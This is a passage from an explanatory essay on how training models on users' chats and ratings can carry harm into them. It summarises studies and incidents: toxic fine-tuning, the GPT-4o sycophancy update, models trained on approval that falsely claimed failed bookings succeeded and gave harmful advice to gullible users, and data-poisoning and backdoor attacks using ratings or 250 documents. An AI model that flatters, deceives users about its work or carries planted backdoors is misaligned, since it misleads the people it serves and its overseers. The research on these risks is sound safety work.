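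Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is the exponential of its average error per word. A perplexity of 4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. UserLM-8b scored 4.33 on messages from WildChat users it hadn't seen, and the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model scored 21.40.

UserLM-8b also picked up habits. Naous and colleagues tested whether a model playing the user would stick to its original request when the assistant couldn't answer and suggested doing something else. UserLM-8b did so 94.65% of the time, compared with 70.95% for GPT-4o. The researchers consider some stubbornness part of the user's role. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

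A model trained on users' words therefore learns to behave like them, at least in phrasing and persistence. None of these evaluations tests whether UserLM-8b also learned to make cruel or dishonest requests. It probably did, since about one in ten user messages in WildChat counted as toxic. Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM-8b may be more prone to toxic language than an ordinary assistant, but they attribute this to the lack of safety training in the model they started from.

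Even if the model did learn such requests, it learned them as something a user writes. Naous and colleagues found that one base model could learn either the user's role or the assistant's, and they treat the two roles as opposites. A developer who forgot to mask the user's turns might therefore get an assistant that predicts rude users well but is still polite itself. Dialog-based learning is more dangerous in this respect because it trains the chatbot to produce the user's words as its own.

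### Experiments with toxic replies

The most direct evidence that models learn the error from replies comes from *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned three chatbots on conversations with a known share of toxic replies. The harmless conversations came from PersonaChat, in which paid participants chat while playing assigned characters.

In the first version, 12,000 of 40,000 examples (30%) had an offensive reply. Some came from Reddit, and others from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot. In the second version, 2,200 of 22,000 examples (10%) had a less obviously wrong reply, which agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a prejudice, or missed signs that the other person was at risk, for instance of self-harm. These examples are closer to the manager's chat because a reader often needs the earlier messages to see what is wrong with the reply.

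Cheruvu and colleagues then gave the chatbots 1,000 toxic messages of the relevant kind and counted toxic replies. These are the results for the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2:

| Training data | Toxic replies, offensive version | Toxic replies, quieter version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic examples included | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
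| Flagged examples kept, with a canned reply | 0.9% | 6.5% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that keeping a bad message and giving it a decent reply is more useful to a developer than deleting the message. A classifier had flagged most of the toxic examples. The researchers kept the first part of each flagged example, including anything unpleasant the person had said, and replaced only the reply with a bland sentence thanking the person for talking. The rate fell below that of the chatbot trained on harmless conversations alone. Deleting the flagged examples worked much less well, partly because the classifier had missed some toxic examples and nothing in the remaining data counteracted them.

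The two smaller chatbots showed the same pattern. BART, the smallest, went from 10% to 79.8% in the quieter version, and the canned reply brought it down to zero. All the chatbots gave almost no toxic replies to non-toxic messages, so a polite user might not have noticed any change.

These percentages are probably too low, because the classifier that judged the replies caught only about 60% of the toxic ones. The researchers had tuned it to avoid false alarms. They trained these chatbots on nothing that might have offset the toxic examples, whereas a large company would normally include safety examples.

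### How many harmful answers it takes

Yang and colleagues tested datasets in which far fewer than thirty per cent of the replies were harmful. They took five open, safety-trained models and fine-tuned them for five practical tasks, such as turning a question into a database query or summarising a chat. They mixed 0, 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful questions with compliant answers into each dataset. Afterwards, they asked each model 700 other harmful questions and recorded how often it gave a harmful answer.

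The database task had by far the largest dataset, with 77,577 examples, so there the harmful answers made up the smallest share:

| Model | None | 100 (0.13%) | 500 (0.64%) | 1,500 (1.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.5% | 51.1% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.7% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | 45.4% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 3.1% | 48.7% | 57.7% | 52.8% |

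For three of the models, roughly one harmful answer in 800 examples was enough to raise the rate to around half. The rate barely changed for the two Llama models at that level but rose substantially at 500. Beyond that point, more harmful answers made little difference.

The share of harmful data doesn't predict the effect well. In the chat-summarising dataset, which is smaller, 100 harmful answers made up 0.7% of the examples, about five times their share in the database task. Yet Gemma 2B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the questions after the summarising task, compared with 51.1% after the database task. Llama 2 7B was also less affected by the summarising task, reaching only 40.6% with 1,500 harmful answers, the highest number tested. In the other 24 of the 25 cases, the highest number brought the model to at least 50%. The surrounding data evidently matters, but the experiment can't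 show which of its features are responsible.

Applying these thresholds to stored chats in general would be a mistake, because the harmful answers came from a safety dataset and broke obvious rules, and the models were small and are now old. A hundred letters like the manager's would each look like ordinary office correspondence. They might teach a model to be unfair to absent colleagues without making it more willing to explain how to steal a car, and Yang and colleagues' test wouldn't detect that unfairness.

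### Harmless data can weaken safety too

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often even when the training text contains no misconduct. If a model refuses less often after a company trains it on users' chats, that change alone doesn't show that the model learned from the users' misconduct.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They then tested the models on 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen because they tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic outputs rose in every model except Llama 2 7B, which showed no credible change. In Google's Gemma 2B, it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%.

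Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found the same when they fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used versions of the datasets without any questions about safety, and tested each model on 440 unsafe instructions. For every pairing of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model carried out substantially more of the unsafe instructions than the original did.

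They also found that chance had a large effect on the results. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples, among other things. In the most extreme case, one version of the Llama model carried out 73% of the unsafe instructions and another 82%, so a researcher who had trained only one version could have reported either figure.

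Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect. Fine-tuning on clean data noticeably raised the rate of harmful answers in only two of their five models, from 11.7% to as much as 21.3% in Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to as much as 4.7% in Qwen 7B. The size of the effect depends on the model and the data.

A fall in refusals is therefore weak evidence on its own. A company would need to compare its model with one trained on an equal number of clean conversations, and repeat both runs several times. Cheruvu and colleagues did roughly this by including a chatbot fine-tuned only on harmless conversations and averaging each figure over three runs. Yang and colleagues also included a clean run for each model and task, and a jump from 0% to over 50% is much larger than the variation Fraser and colleagues saw between seeds.

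To find out why harmless data does this, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the questions in both datasets, then trained it on those answers. This time, safety declined only slightly. They conclude that the damage comes mainly from the newness of the text, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

This matters for stored chats because the replies in a provider's logs came from its own models. A model's own words tend to have high probabilities already, so training on them produces small errors and small corrections. In theory, if a developer trained the current model on a random sample of its own replies, the corrections would at first cancel out on average, even if some of the replies were bad. The manager's letter would make such letters slightly more likely, but objections from other chats would make them less likely, in proportion to how often the model already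 objects.

That balance can fail in two ways. The developer may use old chats to train a newer, more careful model that would have refused the manager. The letter is then new text for that model, and training on it pulls the model back towards its predecessor's habits. The developer may also choose chats in a way that isn't random. If it prefers chats that ended with a satisfied user, such as those with a thumbs-up, it is more likely to include the letter and less likely to include objections that annoyed people.

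## How users' approval becomes a training signal

The simplest way to learn from users' approval is to select well-received chats and train the model to copy their replies. Developers can also train on the approval itself. The manager's thumbs-up then determines which way training moves the weights, in addition to helping the letter get into a dataset.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a rating. Implicit feedback is a reaction that a developer infers from what the user says or does next, such as a complaint, a purchase or a word of thanks.

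Users seldom type praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages by type. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.51% asked for a better version of the previous reply and hinted at what was wrong with it. After the fifth turn, such corrections made up 83.15% of users' messages. A developer who searches ordinary chats for feedback will therefore mostly find complaints. The manager's insistence that his colleague should have caught the problem is also a complaint, directed at the honest reply.

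### Pairs of replies and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two replies to one prompt and a record of which one somebody preferred. The votes on Chatbot Arena produce such pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains an assistant on the pairs directly, without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. The loss for one pair is:

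L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. A reply has probability p under the model being trained and p_ref under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change from p_ref to p counts. The loss falls when the preferred reply's probability rises more, relative to p_ref, than the rejected reply's. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the comparison with the frozen copy also limits how far the model drifts from it.

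Suppose the letter is the preferred reply, the objection is the rejected one, and β is 1. Before training, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities to each reply, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the letter and halves that of the objection, the value in the brackets is about 1.39, σ of that value is 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.22.

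In DPO, halving the probability of the objection counts exactly as much as doubling the probability of the letter. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO can mark a reply as bad, and here it would mark the objection, which was the decent reply. The formula does not include why the manager preferred the letter or whether he should have.

### A single thumbs-up and the KTO loss

A thumbs-up normally rates one reply without comparing it to another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that providers generally get this kind of feedback for free. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a method for training on such feedback that needs only a yes or no for each reply. In the paper's experiments, KTO performed as well as or better than methods that use pairs of replies.

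*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formula. It starts from how much more likely the reply has become than it was under the frozen copy:

r = log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

The loss then depends on the label:

- for a reply marked good, λ_D [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]
- for a reply marked bad, λ_U [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ]

The baseline z₀ reflects how far the model has already moved from the copy on average. The two λ values let a developer weight approval and disapproval differently. In KTO, this idea comes from prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses unequally.

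With β and both λ values set to 1 and z₀ set to 0, the letter starts with a loss of 0.5. If its probability doubles, the loss falls to 0.33, so the thumbs-up leads training to push the probability up. If the manager had clicked thumbs-down, the same doubling would have raised the loss to 0.67, and training would have made such letters rarer.

### Weighing approval against written principles

Large developers usually combine approval with other reward signals. Suppose there are only two, a score for following written principles and a score for user approval, and that approval has the weight w:

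total reward = (1 − w) × principles + w × approval

These invented scores show what happens as w grows:

| Reply | Principles | Approval | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Blame letter | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher, so training makes candour more likely. Both replies score 0.60 at a weight of 0.5, and the letter scores higher above that weight, for example at 0.6.

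The flipping point depends on how far apart the replies are on each score:

w at the flip = gap in principles / (gap in principles + gap in approval)

Both gaps are 0.5 here. But a scorer who doesn't know who made the mistake might well give the letter 0.6 on principles instead of 0.3. The gap in principles then shrinks to 0.2, and the letter scores higher overall once approval's weight passes about 0.29. So an approval weight that is safe when the wrong is obvious can be too high when it is subtle.

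The weights are also relative, so when a developer adds a new signal without changing the old ones, each old signal has a smaller share of the total.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

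The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. It later acknowledged that ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift once the primary reward signal had lost influence. OpenAI didn't say how much weight each signal had, so outsiders can't work out how closely balanced they were.

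OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and the company compared the results. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so users' approval was part of both the training target and the test. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, regardless of how else it has changed.

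Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against the favourable numbers, and it decided to rely on the numbers. It has since promised to add such an evaluation.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

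In this case, OpenAI put real users' ratings into the training of a widely used model, which then behaved worse. This doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. It published no comparison with the same update without the users' ratings. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

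### Whether users prefer replies that excuse them

Ratings can carry a moral error into a model only if users tend to approve of the wrong reply. An early test, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analysed people's choices between pairs of replies, which Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. It estimated how 23 features of the replies affected those choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs and biases, but they also favoured truthful ones.

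*ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's "face", or desired self-image, too much. An assistant can do this by affirming misguided or harmful actions, or by holding back a correction the user needs. The paper found that preference datasets implicitly reward such replies. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which had 1,604 participants, including some who discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

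These results don't clearly distinguish users' desire to be excused from their desire to be told they are right when they are. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid in 41,783 examples from three preference datasets, then rate how agreeable each reply was, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

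| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as the user | Visitors to a public site | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages, users whose moral claim was wrong leaned clearly towards the more agreeable reply. Annotators in the dataset built to study diverse values leaned slightly towards the less agreeable one in such cases.

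These results don't establish that people judge more leniently in their own case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way each dataset was collected may have put people in different roles, but the datasets also contain different prompts and replies. A more agreeable reply doesn't necessarily excuse the user, since someone who picks a gentle objection over a harsh one also adds to the +23.4. Over the whole of Chatbot Arena, the preferred replies were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to agree when they should have pushed back.

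On Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. A company that relies on its users' votes therefore can't assume that users will be more careful when more depends on the answer.

### Sycophancy that comes from elsewhere

A model can also become sycophantic without anyone's ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

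On the test based on ELEPHANT, which includes Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, most of the increase came earlier:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

This is good evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy in general. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-ups, because it doesn't test what happens when a company adds its own users' ratings to the reward. Yang, Zehr and colleagues also point out that much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had already gone through preference training. Some of the users' influence may have reached the fine-tuned models through that data.

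Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the judge's scores, once with instructions that emphasised a value and once with instructions that played it down. Emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, even though no users' approval was involved. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen values also shifted the rate of inappropriate agreement in both directions.

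### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when user approval is the whole reward (equivalent to w = 1 in the earlier formula). They started with the safety-trained, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and had language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the assistant with KTO on the most positive and most negative reactions, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

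In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, and they approved when it supported them. The model behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging theft, violence and drug use, and advising users on how to carry them out.

In another experiment, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and they couldn't see it for themselves. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether users really wanted to travel given the weather.

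It seems unrealistic for every user to reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users gave sensible feedback, and only those whose background suggested they were gullible or overdependent rewarded harmful support. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful support, while it behaved properly with everyone else.

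The same model can therefore behave very differently with different users. Harm to one user in fifty would barely change an average over all users, and someone checking the model with ordinary questions might find nothing wrong. After training, the models often did no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before.

The experiment shows how bad feedback affects a model trained this way, but not how much bad feedback real users give. The researchers wrote the simulated users, and they call the setup unrealistic in a third setting, where users ask whether to try something harmful. They argue that a small minority of people who reward bad replies would be enough to produce the effect, even if nobody deliberately manipulated the ratings.

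### Praise and complaints in real chats

Users sometimes reward bad replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both datasets. When they read through examples, they found that users tended to praise the model when it didn't refuse an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the requests were attempts to get round the model's rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

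This comes close to what the manager does with his thumbs-up, but the observation comes from reading examples and gives no rate. The study also found little sign that refusals drove the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of replies whether users had praised the reply, criticised it or done neither. The models in these chats are old, and a more careful assistant might draw more complaints like the manager's.

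Liu and colleagues then used KTO to train two seven-billion-parameter models on the praise and complaints, and tested them on two benchmarks, neither of which measured moral conduct. Mistral improved on both, in one case by a lot. Vicuna gained almost nothing on the easier benchmark and got worse on the harder one, where its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M. This may be partly because the model that sorted user messages into praise, complaint or neither was right only 55.4% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

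Jin and colleagues got better results by using the content of users' complaints. When a user asks for something different, their method has the model rewrite its earlier reply accordingly. The model then trains on both versions with DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one. If a developer applied this to the manager's chat, the model would be trained to prefer the letter over its objection, even if he had never clicked a button.

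To keep the model from learning from harmful complaints, Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original reply. They also filter the remaining pairs for quality. On their test of how well replies suited individual users, the trained model scored 23.4 points higher than the original model with filtering, but only 2.5 points higher without it.

But the reward model also uses a summary of the user's preferences, based on earlier chats. If the summary includes a preference for replies that take the manager's side, the letter may score well for that reason. The tests covered personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, so they can't show whether the filter would catch an unfair letter.

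### Edits and purchases

Developers can also train models on what users do with a reply. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion tool on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually left in their files after accepting, changing or ignoring its suggestions. The share of suggestions users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant that is rewarded for placing the product a customer went on to buy near the top of its list. The assistant also learns from customers' follow-up messages. A copy of the model reads the conversation and the customer's next message, and the assistant learns to match the probabilities that this copy assigns.

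Dong and colleagues explain that edits are useful feedback because programmers are responsible for the result, so they turn a faulty suggestion into code that works. Shoppers similarly have to live with what they buy. Both groups' behaviour is informative because they face the consequences of their own mistakes. The manager might edit his letter just as carefully, but his edits would make it better at shifting the blame, and his colleague would be harmed.

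### Thanks for work that failed

Users also approve of bad work when they can't see that it is bad. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. It covered 127 runs, some a year long, all with simulated users. In some runs the judge knew the true outcome, in some the model judged itself, and in others the judge was a separate small model that read the user's reaction.

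The reader's first problem was that it scored polite farewells as approval. In an online shop where simulated customers reacted much as people do, this error caused three of five runs to collapse after the first night. One shopper, for whom the model had bought nothing, thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave this reaction the top score.

Kongsilp then built a stricter reader that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With this reader, four of five runs stayed close to those trained on true outcomes for the first two weeks, but they had declined sharply by day 60 for reasons that remain unclear.

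Better reading didn't help in the second benchmark, a customer-service simulation. The customers saw only the conversation, not the bookings database the agent was supposed to update, so they often sincerely thanked it for things it hadn't done. The strict reader accepted 444 conversations as lessons, and 80% of them were failures.

The larger model then fell from 23% to 4% on its exams. The thanks may not explain the whole drop, since the runs trained on true outcomes also fell, to 13%, and the difference isn't statistically significant with three runs each. The contrast was clearest on airline tasks, where the runs that learned from customers' reactions ended at 2% and those that learned from true outcomes ended at 35%.

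These failures were botched bookings rather than moral errors, and the experiment didn't test whether the same thing happens when a reply harms someone outside the chat. It seems reasonable to infer that it does, because users' approval can't reflect what they don't know. A user who half believes his own excuse, or never learns how the letter affected his colleague, will be as sincerely satisfied as those customers were.

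The two cases differ if the manager knows who made the mistake. A customer who discovered that the flight was still booked would presumably take back the thanks, so a developer could improve the feedback by checking the database or asking the customer again later. But telling the manager that his letter had worked would only confirm his thumbs-up.

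## How many users it takes to change a model that everyone shares

The manager's thumbs-up is one rating, and a company as large as OpenAI could collect millions. Training adds up small corrections from many examples. If his chat is one of a million and they all count equally, it supplies a millionth of the total correction, so what the model learns depends almost entirely on the other users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists this dilution argument among the reasons developers have widely seen training on users' feedback as low-risk.

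The argument is right about a single careless click, but it assumes that other users don't make the same mistake and that enough of their chats involve the same question to outweigh his.

### Scattered, shared and concentrated errors

Suppose a million users each compare an honest reply with a flattering one and, being in a hurry, pick at random. The gap between the two totals will typically be about the square root of the number of votes, which is 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total. With 10,000 users, it would be 100 votes, or 1%. So random errors like these matter less as the dataset grows.

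If users favor flattery by 52.5% to 47.5%, the flattering reply wins by about 500 votes among 10,000 users and by about 50,000 among a million. The gap is 5 percentage points both times, so extra data only makes the lean easier for a model to learn. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims had a lean of this kind, and more votes from the same sort of visitor wouldn't shrink it.

If many people like help with shifting blame, the manager's own rating still hardly matters. The model may learn to give that help from other users' ratings, even without his.

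A few people can also concentrate their efforts through data poisoning, which means deliberately placing harmful examples or ratings in training data. They can pick a subject that almost nobody else talks about, so that the millions of other chats have little bearing on it.

### What one persistent user can do with ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested this on open models with seven billion weights, mainly one called Zephyr. Their attacker, like any customer, can type prompts and rate replies but can't write the replies or edit the training data directly. The attacker prompts the model so that it produces a false statement some of the time, and rates that statement favorably when it appears.

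The researchers trained the model on 2,000 rated examples. They built 10% of these to imitate the attacker's chats and took the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They mostly used KTO, a training method that learns from ratings of individual responses.

The attack works because approval changes a model most when it sometimes makes the false statement and sometimes doesn't. The attacker has nothing to approve if the model never makes the statement, and approval changes little if the model always makes it. What the model learns in these contrived chats then carries over to plain questions about the same subject.

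To find the upper limit, the researchers first skipped the chats and put false examples straight into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. No ordinary user could do that. With only prompts and ratings, the results were weaker and much less even:

| What the attacker planted | Falsehood or bad code chosen, multiple choice | Falsehood or bad code produced, open questions |
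|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the method (5% before) | The model went back to its original answers |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | The model went back to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so guessing would score 50%. A result of 51% therefore means the model chose the truth and the falsehood about equally often, which is still a large change from 5%.

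When asked open questions, the model did not state the false facts, even when the researchers used 5,000 examples and poisoned 40% of them. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. With the insecure code, however, 60% of the model's solutions switched off a check that protects the connection to a website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. A model can already write an unfair letter, so the manager's case may be closer to the insecure code than to the invented animal.

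They then tested dilution directly, using the false news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and so doesn't counteract them.

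The effect was far smaller with DPO, which trains on pairs of replies, than with KTO. *LLM Hypnosis* reports 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions for DPO. It calls these results comparable to KTO's, but that description seems generous.

So one user could be enough, but the attack took a hundred or more ratings aimed at a single point. It planted false claims and insecure code. The researchers didn't try to plant a moral view, and they didn't test any provider's actual training process, which may include safeguards that outsiders can't see. They checked that GPT-5 would produce the attacker's statement about as often as the method requires (43% of the time), but they didn't train it on the ratings.

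Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved. A company that looked only at a test like that would have noticed nothing.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Pretraining is harder for an attacker to poison because it uses much more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

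The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The two assumptions lead to very different numbers as the dataset grows:

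| Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (the 600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (the 13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

A bigger dataset is safer only if an attacker needs to supply a fixed share of it. If 250 documents are enough at any size, the extra data just gives the attacker more places to hide them. The last row goes well beyond what Souly and colleagues tested, so it is not a finding about the largest commercial models.

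The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

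Backdoors can fade, though. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Why a moral attitude may take more

Gibberish, a change of language and compliance after a code phrase are all narrow behaviours. The trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, so almost nothing in that data teaches the model to respond to it differently. Quarrels at work, however, are common in people's chats, and many of the replies will be fair to the absent colleague.

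A crude calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model simply learns how often each kind of reply follows each kind of request. An attacker adds k bad examples to N ordinary chats. A fraction q of the ordinary chats contain the same kind of request, and a fraction s of those have the same bad reply. Then:

share of bad replies = (k + s × q × N) / (k + q × N)

For a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, q is zero and the share is 100%, whatever the size of N. For letters about a colleague's mistake, suppose that one chat in a thousand asks for one. With 250 bad examples from the attacker, these invented values give:

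| Ordinary chats | Trigger phrase | Letters, if no other user gets an unfair one | Letters, if 30% of the others are unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 20% | 44% |
| 100 million | 100% | 0.25% | 30% |

In the larger dataset, the attacker's letters have almost no effect. The remaining 30% comes from ordinary users who share the manager's habit, and adding more users like them won't lower it. So for a common moral error, what matters is probably the proportion of relevant chats that contain it. A fixed number of such chats is more of a worry when there are few relevant chats overall.

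Real models generalise rather than count replies like this, so chats about family arguments or bad reviews could also affect how a model writes the letter, for better or worse. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples, and their experiments don't include anything like an attitude towards blame.

There is also evidence that a broad change doesn't always need a trigger. In Yang and colleagues' database task, 100 harmful answers were enough to weaken some models' refusals in general. But database queries have little to do with refusing harmful requests, so the thousands of clean examples probably did little to preserve refusals. A general collection of chats would contain more refusals.

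### What happened to Tay

People often cite Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched on 23 March 2016, as proof that hostile users can corrupt a shared model. Microsoft had said that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people (Fortune, 2016). Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

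Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. The company had built filters and tested Tay with different groups of users, but it says it overlooked this attack. It doesn't say what the vulnerability was, and a spokesperson said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

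Tay made many of its worst posts because users told it to repeat after them, which a chatbot can do without learning anything. Other offensive replies were not repetitions, and eWeek describes Tay as parroting at first and later generating such posts itself. This looks more like learning, but it doesn't prove that the model's weights had changed. Tay might have reused stored messages, responded to the current conversation, or drawn on its original training data. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you", which could describe a separate memory for each user.

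A coordinated minority got Tay, a public chatbot, to post offensive messages within a day. But no one has established that they changed how Tay answered innocent questions from people outside the group. Weeks and colleagues may be right that Tay learned from its users, but Microsoft never published enough to settle the question.

The number of users doesn't seem to have been the problem. Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China by then, and the company called the experience great.

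### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

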